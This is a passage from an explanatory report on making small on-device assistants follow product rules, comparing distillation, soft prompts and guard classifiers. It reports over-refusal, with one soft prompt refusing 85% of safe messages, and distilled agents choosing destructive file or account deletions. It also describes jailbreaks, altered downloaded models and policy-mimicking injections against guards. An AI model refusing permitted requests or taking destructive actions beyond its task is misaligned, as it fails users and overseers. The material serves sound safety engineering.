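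In the basic form of the technique, teacher and student are copies of one model. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) note in *Learning by Distilling Context* that the copies start with the same weights, so only the difference in their inputs drives the training. If the model ignores the rules in its prompt, then p_teacher(y | prompt, x) equals p_student(y | x), the divergence is zero from the start, and the student learns nothing. If the teacher misinterprets the rules, the student learns the same errors. For example, a student that perfectly imitated the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Lei and colleagues tested would refuse valid and off-topic questions equally often.

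A model that follows its prompt fairly often can still teach itself something. Ye and colleagues at Microsoft distilled system prompts for two tasks into several models, each of which learned from a frozen copy of itself. In their version the student writes a reply first, and training then compares its probabilities with the teacher's at every token of that reply. This lets the student practice on its own mistakes instead of on text it would never have written. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model scored as follows (in percent):

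| Task | No prompt | With prompt | Ordinary context distillation | Ye and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Spotting harmful text | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

The trained model did better without the prompt than the original model did with it. The gain in the second row is less impressive than it looks, because 30.7% is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, and much of the gain may come from learning the answer format. That row also measures whether the model can label harmful text, not whether it declines to write it.

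A larger teacher that does follow the prompt is the safer choice for a device maker. The teacher runs in a data center during training, so its prompt can be far longer than the device's context window. The oven maker could write ten pages of rules, exceptions and examples, have a large model apply them to thousands of questions, and train the 3-billion-parameter model on the result. It should also keep the teacher fixed. When Ye and colleagues let a 3-billion-parameter Qwen teacher change along with the student, the medical score was 50.0%, compared with 56.8% with a frozen teacher.

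### A guard model as the teacher

*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues at the phone chip maker Qualcomm, 2026) tests distillation for safety on models of this size. The teacher is a small language model paired with a 1-billion-parameter guard model that checks its replies. When the guard labels a reply unsafe, the system shows a fixed refusal instead. The student is the language model alone, with its 4-bit weights frozen. Training adjusts only 100 vectors placed before the user's message.

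A soft prompt is a set of vectors. Training adjusts their values directly until the model's replies change, so the vectors need not correspond to any words. This may be why a soft prompt can steer a model that does not reliably follow written rules.

Let p(r | x) be the probability that the guarded pair returns reply r to message x, and let q(r | x, W) be the same probability for the student with soft prompt W. Alfarra and colleagues choose W to reduce the total variation distance between them:

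D = ½ × Σ |p(r | x) − q(r | x, W)|

This distance is the most that the two systems' probabilities for the same outcome can differ. If it is 0.05, the student's chance of giving a harmful reply is at most 5 percentage points above the teacher's. The guarantee covers only messages for which training has made the distance small, so it offers little assurance for requests unlike the training data.

The distance is hard to minimize directly, so each training step uses a substitute:

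1. The original model writes a reply y to a message.
2. The guard estimates the probability a that y is safe.
3. Training adjusts the soft prompt to increase a × min(0, log(q(y) ÷ a)) + (1 − a) × min(0, log(q(refusal) ÷ (1 − a))).

The first half of the sum favors keeping the original reply, and the second half favors the refusal. The "min" removes any reward for making the refusal more probable than the level set by the guard's estimate. Training needed only one pass through 10,000 messages, which nobody had to label because the guard classifies the replies as safe or unsafe.

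Alfarra and colleagues tried this on four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and measured safety with a larger guard model, Llama Guard 3 8B. On the 400 harmful prompts of the HarmBench benchmark, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model replied safely 71% of the time on its own and 99% of the time with its guard. The soft prompt achieved a good part of that gain. It improved safety by 20% over the original model for both the 2-billion Gemma and the 3-billion Llama. Against a well-known family of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), it raised the 3-billion Llama's share of safe replies from 37% to 77%.

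The study also tested storing the learned behavior in a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights added to the frozen ones. Adapters with as many trainable values as the soft prompts also improved safety, but sometimes scored more than 20 points lower than the prompts. A steering vector, which shifts the model's internal activity at one layer, made the 1-billion-parameter model slightly safer but the 3-billion-parameter model less safe.

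The training objective mattered at least as much. Fitting the soft prompt to the text of the training set cut the score on IFEval, the test of simple instructions, from 58.4% to 28.6%. Reinforcement learning on the guard's verdicts preserved that score but did little for safety. Minimizing KL divergence instead of total variation produced similar safety, and the 3-billion Llama did about as well on IFEval and grade-school math. On MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, the KL version cut the 1-billion Llama's score by 20%. A more serious weakness appeared when the researchers sent the 3-billion Llama 2,000 safe messages:

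| Version | Refuses safe messages (%) | IFEval (%) | Grade-school math (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.3 | 58.4 | 52.2 |
| Original model with guard | 35.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Soft prompt, KL divergence | 84.6 | 57.0 | 45.0 |
| Soft prompt, total variation | 36.1 | 53.5 | 49.6 |

The safe messages come from a dataset about harmful content, so many probably touch on sensitive subjects, and even the original model refused over a quarter of them. But a soft prompt that makes a model refuse 85% of them would ruin a product. The problem barely showed up in IFEval, so a device maker that relied on IFEval alone could have shipped that soft prompt.

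A soft prompt adds much less computation and memory use than a guard, though the difference depends on the size of the main model. The 3-billion-parameter Llama needs 6.24 billion arithmetic operations to generate one token. The soft prompt raises this to 6.80 billion (9% more), and the guard raises it to 8.68 billion (39% more). For the 1-billion-parameter model, the soft prompt again adds 9%, while the guard more than doubles the computation. The soft prompt increases memory use by less than 1%, compared with 30% to 100% for a guard. It also takes up 100 tokens of a phone model's 4,096-token context window.

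The students' measured safety gains depend on which model judges their responses. The teacher's guard and the main judge both belong to the Llama Guard family, so a student could score well just by learning what that family tends to rate as safe. With IBM's Granite Guardian as the judge, the 1-billion-parameter Llama was already safe on 92.3% of the HarmBench prompts before any training, and the soft prompt raised this to 98.3%. The 3-billion-parameter model rose from 95.8% to 98.5%. Safety improved under both judges, but Granite Guardian rated far fewer of the responses unsafe before training.

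The experiments covered general harm, not product rules, but Alfarra and colleagues sketch an extension in which the guard sorts replies into several categories and the system has a set response to each. An oven maker could add a category for replies unrelated to cooking. The maker would need a classifier that recognizes such replies, but only during training.

### Safety training without human labels

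In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) at Samsung studied whether automatic feedback is enough for companies that can't afford many human annotators. They used four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. "Weak supervision" here means that other models do all the grading.

The researchers first removed the models' existing safety training, using 15,582 harmful questions with harmful answers, so that any safety measured later would come from their method. Their system then ran a loop in which it rewrote known harmful prompts to vary them and hide their intent, and collected several replies to each from the model in training. One grader model scored the replies for safety and another for helpfulness. The system paired contrasting replies and, after about every 1,000 pairs, ran a round of preference training that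 used both scores. It then attacked the updated model. Fifteen passes through the loop produced five to eight rounds of training, depending on the model.

The automatic method improved safety scores over the stripped models by 41.2% on a set of attack prompts and by 35.0% on SALAD-Bench, a larger safety benchmark. Helpfulness on harmless prompts fell by 4.1%. The method also outperformed the same kind of preference training on about 70,000 examples labeled with human supervision, by 17.1% on the attack prompts and 12.3% on SALAD-Bench, while using 6 to 11 times less data. Human raters preferred it too, by smaller margins of 7.9% for safety and 2.7% for helpfulness.

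These results are good evidence that models of 1 to 2 billion parameters can learn from automatic feedback to refuse harmful requests. They do not show that the method would improve the models device makers download today, which already have safety training. Saha and colleagues warn that performance may differ when the method starts from such a model. The larger figures also warrant caution because the automatic scores differ from the human ratings.

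### Skill without safety

Critics point out that distillation can pass on a teacher's abilities without its restraint. The best-known examples are distilled reasoning models, such as the series that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained using its large reasoning model R1. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a model distilled from R1 was less safe than the model it started from in every safety test, and called for further safety training after distillation. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) describes safety-enhanced versions of the whole series.

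More recent results are mixed. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher wrote toxic text in response to 20.3% of harmless prompts, against 17.7% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. They also agreed with stereotypes about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%). But they protected private information better, leaking it 49.7% of the time instead of 96.5% in one test under attack. *DART* (2026), which trained a student to judge when different treatment of demographic groups is justified, found that the student learned the teacher's reasoning without the unstated limits that kept the teacher's explanations safe. After a further stage of auditing and repair, the student was more accurate and less toxic than the original model.

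Even harmless training data can weaken refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) describes distilling three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters into related models with 2 to 3 billion, using a standard set of ordinary instructions. Distillation raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 12.2% to 39.8% on the HarmBench benchmark. On another benchmark, SORRY-Bench, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma's rate rose from 16.0% to 51.4%. When the role tags were left out of the training text, Gemma's rate rose only to 19.2%, but it followed instructions somewhat less well. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did about as much damage to Gemma as distillation, so the larger "teacher" model was probably not the main cause.

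In most of these cases, nobody was trying to teach the student safety. These cases show that a student does not automatically learn its teacher's safe behavior, which is a reason to include safety examples in every round of training. The o1-mini experiment is more worrying because the researchers tried to teach refusal and the smallest student still became less safe.

### Traits that nobody meant to teach

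A teacher model can also pass on habits through data that seem unrelated to them, which Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. They instructed a teacher to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes came to name the same animal as its favorite. A careless attitude to heat could perhaps pass to a student in the same way.

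In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a trait closer to an appliance's risks. They trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts when milder actions were available. They then had it write plans for tasks that called for no deletion, discarded every plan that mentioned deleting anything, and trained student models on the rest. When given ambiguous tasks, such as "Dealing with a suspicious file," an 8-billion-parameter Llama student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, against 1.2% for the untrained model. For a 3-billion-parameter student of the same teacher, the figures were 16.6% and 3.6%. A second model that inspected the training data found almost nothing to remove, and removing what it flagged did not help.

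The size of the effect varied widely, with three training runs of the 3-billion-parameter student giving rates of 28.0%, 21.8% and 0%. Part of the 8-billion-parameter student's increase came from learning to act at once instead of investigating, since a control student reached 6.9% even though its teacher preferred reversible actions. When the prompt explicitly forbade destruction, students almost always obeyed. The danger is therefore mostly in situations that no rule covers, such as when a guest tells the oven to "finish this quickly" and the model has to choose a temperature.

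*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is fragile. In its experiments with animal preferences, the effect appeared only with low-rank adapters of certain sizes and disappeared when all of the weights were trained. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained from a teacher that favored wolves mentioned them in up to 50.4% of replies under the system prompt used in its training, but in only about 13% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%. These results offer an appliance maker limited reassurance, because it would probably train low-rank adapters and its oven would use the same system prompt every day.

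Inspecting the data is not enough to rule out subliminal learning, but a maker can reduce the risk by choosing a teacher model with a good record and testing both teacher and student on ambiguous requests. Better training methods may also help. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) reports a form of distillation that keeps the usual gains in ability while transferring much less of the teacher's preference for an animal. For an oven maker with a reputable teacher, subliminal learning seems a smaller worry than the ordinary loss of refusals.

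### Changing a trained rule

A company can edit a system prompt in a minute, but changing a trained rule requires retraining, which the supplier of a shared model cannot do for every product. This is the strongest of the three objections for product rules.

The usual reply is to leave the shared model alone and train a small adapter for each product. A low-rank adapter replaces a weight matrix W₀ with

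W = W₀ + s × B × A

where W₀ stays frozen, s is a fixed scale, and B and A are narrow matrices that training fills in. If W₀ has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it holds 9 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 3,000 rows and 8 columns, A has 8 rows and 3,000 columns, and together they hold 48,000. One phone could therefore store a single model and a separate adapter for each app.

Context distillation fits this arrangement well because the prompt specifies the behavior to be trained. *Generative Prompt Internalization* (2024) trains an adapter for one application's fixed prompt. The student model learns to reproduce the behavior of a copy that sees the prompt, and to write out the prompt and the reason its behavior should change. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) notes that context distillation lets developers create many specialized models without collecting data for each. Training also needs little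 computing power. Ye and colleagues at Microsoft distilled each of their system prompts in 50 steps of 128 examples, and Dang and colleagues estimate that all their experiments would take about 24 hours in total on one data-center chip.

An adapter is still slower to change than a prompt, because the maker has to test each new version and get it onto the devices. Like Apple's add-ons, an adapter may also need retraining whenever the supplier updates the base model.

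Keeping the written rules in the prompt as a backup can do harm. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, trained prompts and hints into models in 14 setups and then showed the models the same text again. In 8 of the setups, accuracy fell, and the models got questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the text. Adding a training penalty for differences between the replies with and without the prompt reduced such errors in 12 setups, by 7.2 percentage points on average. A maker who wants both a trained rule and a written one should therefore test them together. Correcting a trained rule with a new line in the prompt is riskier still, because it relies on the small model to follow its prompt, which it does not do reliably.

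### The oven's three rules

"Discuss only cooking" is the oven rule best suited to an adapter. It will rarely change, it applies to every conversation, and occasional mistakes do little harm. The maker could give a large teacher model a detailed policy and have it answer cooking questions, plainly off-topic questions, and off-topic questions phrased as recipes. The training set should also include harmful requests with plain refusals, to protect the model's existing safety training. Before shipping, the maker should compare the old and new models on all these kinds of request.

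The rule "Give no medical advice" can be trained into the same adapter, but it takes more care. The teacher's policy would have to cover how to respond to questions about allergies, burns and choking, and the training examples would have to include helpful answers alongside refusals. A small model could easily learn to refuse any sentence containing the word "allergy". The family would probably notice this within a week, but the maker would learn of it only if the family complained.

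Training is a poor way to enforce the 230 °C limit. It can make a forbidden setting unlikely, but not impossible. If 100,000 ovens each received one request a week for a temperature above the limit, and the model produced the forbidden setting for one request in a thousand, 100 ovens a week would get the wrong instruction. The limit may also differ in next year's oven, which would then need its own adapter. If the cap is in the oven's ordinary software instead, an engineer only has to change one number.

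## The case for a separate safety classifier on the device

The oven's software can block a forbidden temperature by comparing it with a set limit, but it can't catch medical advice this way because the advice can take any wording. The oven's maker could add a guard model that labels each question or reply as allowed or not, and have ordinary software block anything labeled as not allowed.

The argument for a separate safety classifier on the device is that judging text is a narrower task than obeying open-ended rules. An assistant told to give no medical advice has to follow that rule instead of the user's request and write a refusal. A classifier only has to recognize a medical question. Its developer can train it on many thousands of labeled examples of that one decision and then count its mistakes. A small classifier could therefore be reliable even when an assistant of the same size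 is not.

Some evidence supports this. The 1-billion-parameter guard that Alfarra and colleagues used as a teacher made an assistant of the same size much safer. At Apple, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, compared a 300-million-parameter classifier with one of 7 billion. They used the F1 score, the standard measure for classifiers:

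F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. The small model scored 79.3 out of 100 on WildGuard, a public test set, and the large one scored 73.5. Both did badly on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, scoring 23.1 and 20.7. After Ilin and colleagues cleaned the training data and combined several datasets, the small model reached 68.6 on ToxicChat, so the data made a much larger difference than model size.

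A guard is also easier to replace than trained-in behavior. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, points out that developers can update, calibrate and monitor a guard independently of the assistant. The oven's maker could ship a better guard without changing how the assistant talks about food, and could keep the same guard when switching to a newer assistant. The maker would still need a way to deliver the update to an oven that may never go online.

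### A detector that only looks for scams

On October 14, 2026, Google DeepMind and GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, announced a scam detector that is a good example of a small on-device model with one narrow job. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) describes it as using lightweight Gemma models that run on the phone and send no data to the cloud. The messaging apps that scammers use often encrypt messages, so the phone is one of the few places where software can check them. Neither the government nor a server-based filter can do so in transit.

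The detector works in two steps, according to a report by the Thai news site Post Today (2026). A general filter looks for risky messages, and the Gemma model analyzes the conversation only when the filter finds one, which saves power. The developers fine-tuned the model on the patterns of local scams, using anonymous reports. The model looks for signs such as a false claim to be an official, pressure to act quickly, or a request for a one-time password. If it classifies the other person as probably a scammer, the phone warns the user.

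Users can't talk this model out of its task because it doesn't converse with anyone. Its mistakes also do less harm than an assistant's, because it only issues a warning and the user decides what to do. Post Today reports that it is 89% accurate, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tested conversations were scams. If only one in a hundred had been a scam, a detector that never gave a warning would have been 99% accurate.

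Reports differ on when the public could first use the detector. Post Today gives October 14, but a CNA headline from that day, *GovTech and Google DeepMind developing real-time detection of AI scams on devices* (2026), suggests that it was still being developed. On November 4, *GovTech's new AntiScam Pango app analyses notifications to flag suspicious conversations* (Wong, 2026) reported a new app from the same two organizations that checks message notifications from services including WhatsApp and Telegram. This is probably the same detector. It has been in use for two months at most, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

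### Where a guard sits and how it decides

A guard for an assistant can check text at three points. An input check classifies the user's message before the assistant receives it, so the assistant does no work on a blocked message. But a harmless question can get a forbidden answer. "I touched the oven rack, what now?" could produce a sensible sentence about cool water or a paragraph of invented medical advice, and an input check cannot predict which. An output check classifies the message and the finished reply together, so it can catch the invented advice, but the user has to wait until the assistant has finished writing. In a token-by-token check, the guard classifies the reply again as each token arrives, and the software cuts the reply off if the guard flags it. This avoids the wait, but an oven with a speaker may already have spoken part of a forbidden reply by the time the guard detects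 it.

Most guards assign a label from a fixed list. Meta's Llama Guard models output "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a category number. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for borderline text. The surrounding software then maps each label to an action, such as a refusal, a warning or a log entry.

Many guards also produce a score. A common method takes the two numbers, z_yes and z_no, that the model calculates for "yes" and "no" as its next word, and converts them into a value between 0 and 1:

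s = exp(z_yes) ÷ (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If z_yes is 1.5 and z_no is 0.5, then s is about 0.73. The software compares s with a threshold, often 0.5, and blocks the text if s is higher. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text. Because the threshold is outside the model, a developer can change it without retraining the model.

A guard can also score each category separately. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) built classifiers with seven categories and an adjustable threshold for each. A device maker could, for example, block text about self-harm at a score of 0.3 but text about fraud only at 0.6.

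### Shrinking a language model into a guard

The most flexible guards are generative, meaning that they are language models fine-tuned to write a verdict instead of a reply. They start with a broad knowledge of language, but early ones were too large for phones. In 2024 Meta released one that fit. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4*, describe how they reduced a general language model with about 1.2 billion parameters to a guard that takes up 440 MB:

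| Step | Size afterwards |
|---|---|
| Original model at 16 bits per weight | 2.8 GB |
| Remove 4 of the 16 layers and narrow the rest | 2.1 GB |
| Store most weights in 4 bits | 0.9 GB |
| Store the input word table in 4 bits | 0.5 GB |
| Keep only 20 of about 128,000 possible output tokens | 0.44 GB |

The researchers measured how much each layer changed the vectors passing through it and removed the layers that changed them least. In the remaining layers, they chose which units to keep based on the strength of each unit's typical signal.

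To quantize the weights, they divided them into groups of 256 and gave each group a scale, s. A weight w then became

s × round(w ÷ s), with the rounded number limited to the range −8 to 7

where s is the largest weight in the group (ignoring signs) divided by 7.5. If the largest weight is 0.15, s is 0.02, and a weight of 0.047 becomes 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. Only 16 values are possible, so each fits in 4 bits. The researchers applied this rounding during fine-tuning, which let the model adjust to the errors it introduced.

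The last step in the table, trimming the output layer, works only for a classifier. An assistant may need any word in its vocabulary, but this guard needs only 20 tokens: "safe", "unsafe", the numbers 1 to 14 for its categories, and four for punctuation and endings. Cutting the output layer to those tokens reduced it from 262.6 million parameters to about 41,000 and saved 131 MB without changing any verdict. The researchers also trained the guard to match the outputs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, which raised its F1 score by 1.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

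On Meta's own English test set, the compressed guard had an F1 score of 90.4, slightly above the uncompressed 1-billion-parameter version (89.9) but below the 8-billion-parameter version (93.9). It wrongly flagged 8.4% of harmless texts, about twice the larger model's 4.0%. The compressed guard matched or beat the uncompressed one in four of the eight other languages Meta tested, but in French, compression lowered the F1 score from 93.9 to 87.3 and raised the false positive rate from 1.2% to 7.2%. The guard on a phone sold across Europe would need testing in every language the phone supports.

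Later guards have gained more from better training data than from compression. *HaloGuard 1.0* introduces two, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Astroware wrote a "constitution" of 46 policies, divided it into 2,940 subcategories, and had language models generate training prompts for each. Every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same subject and similar vocabulary but a different intent. For an appliance, the pair might be a question about how to cause a grease fire and one about how to put it out. A classifier that only learned to react to "grease fire" would get one of the two wrong, so training on pairs pushes the model to learn the difference in intent.

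Across seven public test sets, the 0.8-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 score of 90.9, the highest of any open guard Astroware compared, including some with up to 27 billion parameters. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones, though Astroware attributes most of the apparent misses to labeling mistakes in the test sets. The 4-billion-parameter version scored only slightly higher, at 92.0, which again suggests that this task does not need a large model. *HaloGuard 1.0* covers only input checks, so a device maker who wants to check replies needs another guard. The paper describes Qwen3Guard as broader, with one version that writes a verdict on a prompt or reply and another that monitors a reply token by token.

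### Encoders and word statistics

An encoder classifier is a neural network that processes the whole message in one pass and outputs a score for each label. Each word's vector reflects the words on both sides of it. Encoders cannot write text, but they often have at most a tenth as many parameters as a small generative guard and run much faster.

*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) puts a separate safety classifier on ordinary Android phones. The classifier checks whether the on-device assistant should answer a prompt. If not, the user gets a standard refusal and the assistant never receives the prompt. The researchers first tried lists of forbidden keywords, but these did not generalize. They then listed 61 kinds of harm and asked GPT-4o for 40 prompts of each kind, 20 that it could answer and 20 that it could not, which gave them 2,440 labeled examples. Of the seven classifiers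 they trained on these, an encoder called ELECTRA was the most accurate, at 97.75%. The simplest neural networks, trained from scratch, scored between 93% and 95%.

On phones, the finished guard stopped over 85% of harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, and filtered prompts with 94% accuracy. Each check took about 135 milliseconds, too short for most users to notice. Nakka and colleagues stress that a separate guard keeps working if the assistant itself is compromised, for example because someone has altered a downloaded model so that it misbehaves once compressed. Trained-in safety offers no protection in that case. But GPT-4o wrote and labeled the training prompts, so ELECTRA's 97.75% test accuracy mainly measures how well it learned to match GPT-4o's labels for which questions are answerable. Error rates in an earlier version of the paper imply a test set of only 488 prompts, of which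 ELECTRA got 11 wrong.

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) used a stronger teacher and far more data. They had Llama Guard 3 8B label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets, then trained a range of small students on those labels. The encoder student took about 24 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor, while guards with billions of parameters can take seconds. The students did about as well as the teacher on hostile prompts but worse on a cleaner reference set. The smallest generative student wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, against 4.8% for the teacher, but that difference is only about six of the 600 harmless prompts set aside for the test and could easily be chance.

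da Cruz Filho and colleagues also tested which parts of the recipe mattered. Only one was decisive, which was correcting for how rarely some categories appeared in the training data. Public datasets contain few examples about self-harm, for instance, and a classifier trained on them as they are can score well while almost never using that label.

The cheapest classifiers use no language model. They represent a message by counting words or fragments of words and giving more weight to the rarer ones:

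weight of a word = its count in the message × log(total messages ÷ messages containing the word)

A word that occurs in nearly every message, such as "the", gets a weight near zero. The simplest classifiers multiply each weight by a number learned in training and add up the results. More elaborate ones run the weights through hundreds of small decision trees. Both kinds are small enough to fit on almost any device.

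*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared how well five classifiers of this kind and neural networks that normally run on a graphics processor (GPU) detect jailbreak prompts from nine public collections. On held-out prompts from a mixture of all nine collections, the best decision-tree classifier came within one point of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's F1 score, at about a fifth of the cost.

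The simple classifiers failed badly on unfamiliar data. Majhi and colleagues trained them on four collections and tested them on the other five, where the attacks are phrased differently. All of them scored below about 43. Since 97% of the test prompts were attacks, a program that flagged every prompt would have scored over 98. The classifiers missed most attacks because the words in them had never appeared in training and so carried almost no weight. They rated 72% of the attacks as clearly harmless.

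That confidence undermines an otherwise attractive design, in which a lightweight classifier handles the easy cases and passes uncertain ones to a better model. Majhi and colleagues built such a system and found that the classifier could handle 80% of familiar prompts with almost no loss in performance. On unfamiliar prompts, it passed on only 20%, and the whole system's F1 score rose only from 43.5 to 57.3. The Singapore detector also uses a lightweight filter to decide when to run its language model, Gemma. If that filter similarly misses unfamiliar cases, Gemma will never analyze conversations involving a new kind of scam.

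Simple classifiers beat the Gemma model by more than 26 points in one test, where the researchers disguised the familiar prompts with digits in place of letters, typing errors and invisible characters. Fragments of words often survive such changes, which may explain part of the result. A 130-million-parameter network of a newer design, Mamba, scored 96.0 on the familiar prompts and 92.7 on the disguised ones, and it handled unfamiliar attacks better. It is small enough for a phone, but it ran much more slowly without a GPU.

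An encoder seems the best starting point for a device maker when memory is limited. A word-counting classifier can help as an extra filter for known attacks, but it should not be able to approve a message.

### The budget for one phone

A guard needs memory in addition to what the assistant uses. At 4 bits per weight, a 3-billion-parameter assistant needs 1.5 GB. Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 adds 0.44 GB, which raises the total by 29% to 1.94 GB. The smaller HaloGuard would add about 0.4 GB at 4 bits, though Astroware's scores may not hold at that precision. An encoder with 100 million parameters, stored at 8 bits, would add only 0.1 GB. A recent phone with 12 GB could fit any of these guards alongside the assistant and the working memory for the conversation. An oven with 2 GB could hold the encoder but not much else.

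Delay is the harder constraint. The wait before the user sees or hears anything depends on where the checks are. With an input check alone, it is

wait = input check + assistant's time to its first word

With a full output check as well, the phone must hold back the reply until the assistant has finished it:

wait = input check + time to first word + time to write the rest + output check

On a Motorola Razr phone, Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 took up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token, after which it wrote at least 30 tokens per second. Its verdict is only a few tokens long, so nearly all of the delay comes before the first one. Suppose the assistant takes 1 second to produce its first word, then writes 20 tokens per second, and a typical reply has 100 tokens. Using Nakka and colleagues' 0.135 seconds for the encoder, and assuming that an output check takes as long as an input check, the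 waits are:

| Guard | Total memory for the models | Wait with input check | Wait with input and output checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 GB | 1.0 s | not applicable |
| Encoder, 100 million parameters | 1.6 GB | 1.1 s | 6.3 s |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 1.94 GB | 3.5 s | 11.0 s |

Eleven seconds of silence is too long for a voice assistant. With the encoder, generating the reply takes nearly all of the 6.3 seconds, so a faster guard would barely help. The phone could instead check the reply one sentence at a time. If the first sentence has 15 tokens, the encoder could clear it after about 2 seconds, and the phone could check the next sentence while speaking the first. With Llama Guard, clearing the first sentence would still take nearly 7 seconds. The guard would also have to classify each sentence without the ones that follow, and a reply may not become medical advice until its third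 sentence.

These figures overstate the delay on new phones, because Fedorov and colleagues used a 2024 phone's main processor and left its neural accelerator idle. However, an output check would take longer than the times in the table because it has more text to process than an input check. The phone could run the input check while the assistant starts its reply, which would cut Llama Guard's wait from 3.5 seconds to 2.5, but only if the two models did not slow each other down. A reasonable design for a phone in late 2026 is an encoder on the input and a sentence-by-sentence check on the output. If the phone has memory to spare, a generative guard could take over the output check for riskier subjects.

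### Rules that a generic guard does not know

A guard trained on a general list of harms is not trained to enforce the oven maker's rules. A question about football fits none of its categories, so the guard will correctly label it safe and the assistant will answer it. The gap is easier to miss with the rule against medical advice, which seems to match a category, since Da Cruz Filho and colleagues' list includes harmful medical, legal and financial advice. But the oven's maker forbids the subject altogether, and a correct statement of the standard dose of ibuprofen is not harmful, so a guard that works as intended will let it through. A guard could score 100 on every public test set and still not enforce two of the oven's three rules.

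One solution is to train a classifier for the product. The maker could have a large model write several thousand questions, some about cooking, some about medicine and some about neither, label them according to a detailed policy, and train an encoder on the result. Nakka and colleagues needed only 2,440 examples for their guard. The policy would be in the classifier's weights, so the classifier would not have to follow instructions. Changing the policy would mean retraining the classifier, but that is much less work than retraining the assistant. Majhi and colleagues' results suggest that the classifier could also fail on questions phrased unlike those in its training data, so the maker should collect questions from real cooks as well as from a language model.

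Custom-policy guards avoid the retraining by taking the policy as text. Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter model that the French company Mistral AI released in August 2026, takes an instruction about how strict to be, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text to judge. It returns the score s from the formula above. Mistral AI chose this design because the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity tool and harmful on a mental-health platform, according to *Introducing Shieldstral*. The oven's maker could ask "Does this text ask for medical advice?" and change the question later without retraining the model.

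But a guard that takes its policy as text has to follow a written instruction, which small models do unreliably. If Shieldstral flagged anything harmful regardless of the question it was given, the maker would be no better off than with a fixed list.

The technical report *Shieldstral* (2026) describes training designed to prevent this. In the 54.1 million training examples, the same text often appears with several questions. A message urging someone to set fire to a house at night gets "yes" for a question about violence and "no" for one about a closely related harm that the message does not involve. For 4.4 million of the examples, a language model rewrote a harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a similar one. The training also varies the wording of questions and instructions so that the guard does not depend on particular phrasing.

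Mistral AI then tested the guard on 52 narrow categories and the broader groups above them, with one fixed question for each. It designed these categories separately from those used in training and used different language models to write the texts. In a typical pair, one text describes physical violence and the other a kidnapping, and the question is about deliberate physical harm. Shieldstral's F1 score was 91.3. A guard that ignored the question and flagged both texts in every pair would have 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 score of 66.7, so Shieldstral must have used the question most of the time. This result is the best available evidence that a model of 3 billion parameters can apply a written policy when it has been trained for exactly that task.

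The test still differs considerably from enforcing the oven's rules. Its questions are single sentences about kinds of harm, while "discuss only cooking" is not about harm, and a realistic medical rule would need exceptions. Mistral AI built both the guard and the test. A user could also write a message designed to look like part of the policy, because the guard receives both as one sequence of tokens. Lei and colleagues' 21 single-purpose assistants would make a more direct test. A researcher could turn each assistant's scope into a question for Shieldstral and measure how many valid and off-topic requests it labels correctly. If it clearly beat general models of its size, which mostly failed to tell valid requests from off-topic ones, that would strongly support custom-policy guards on devices.

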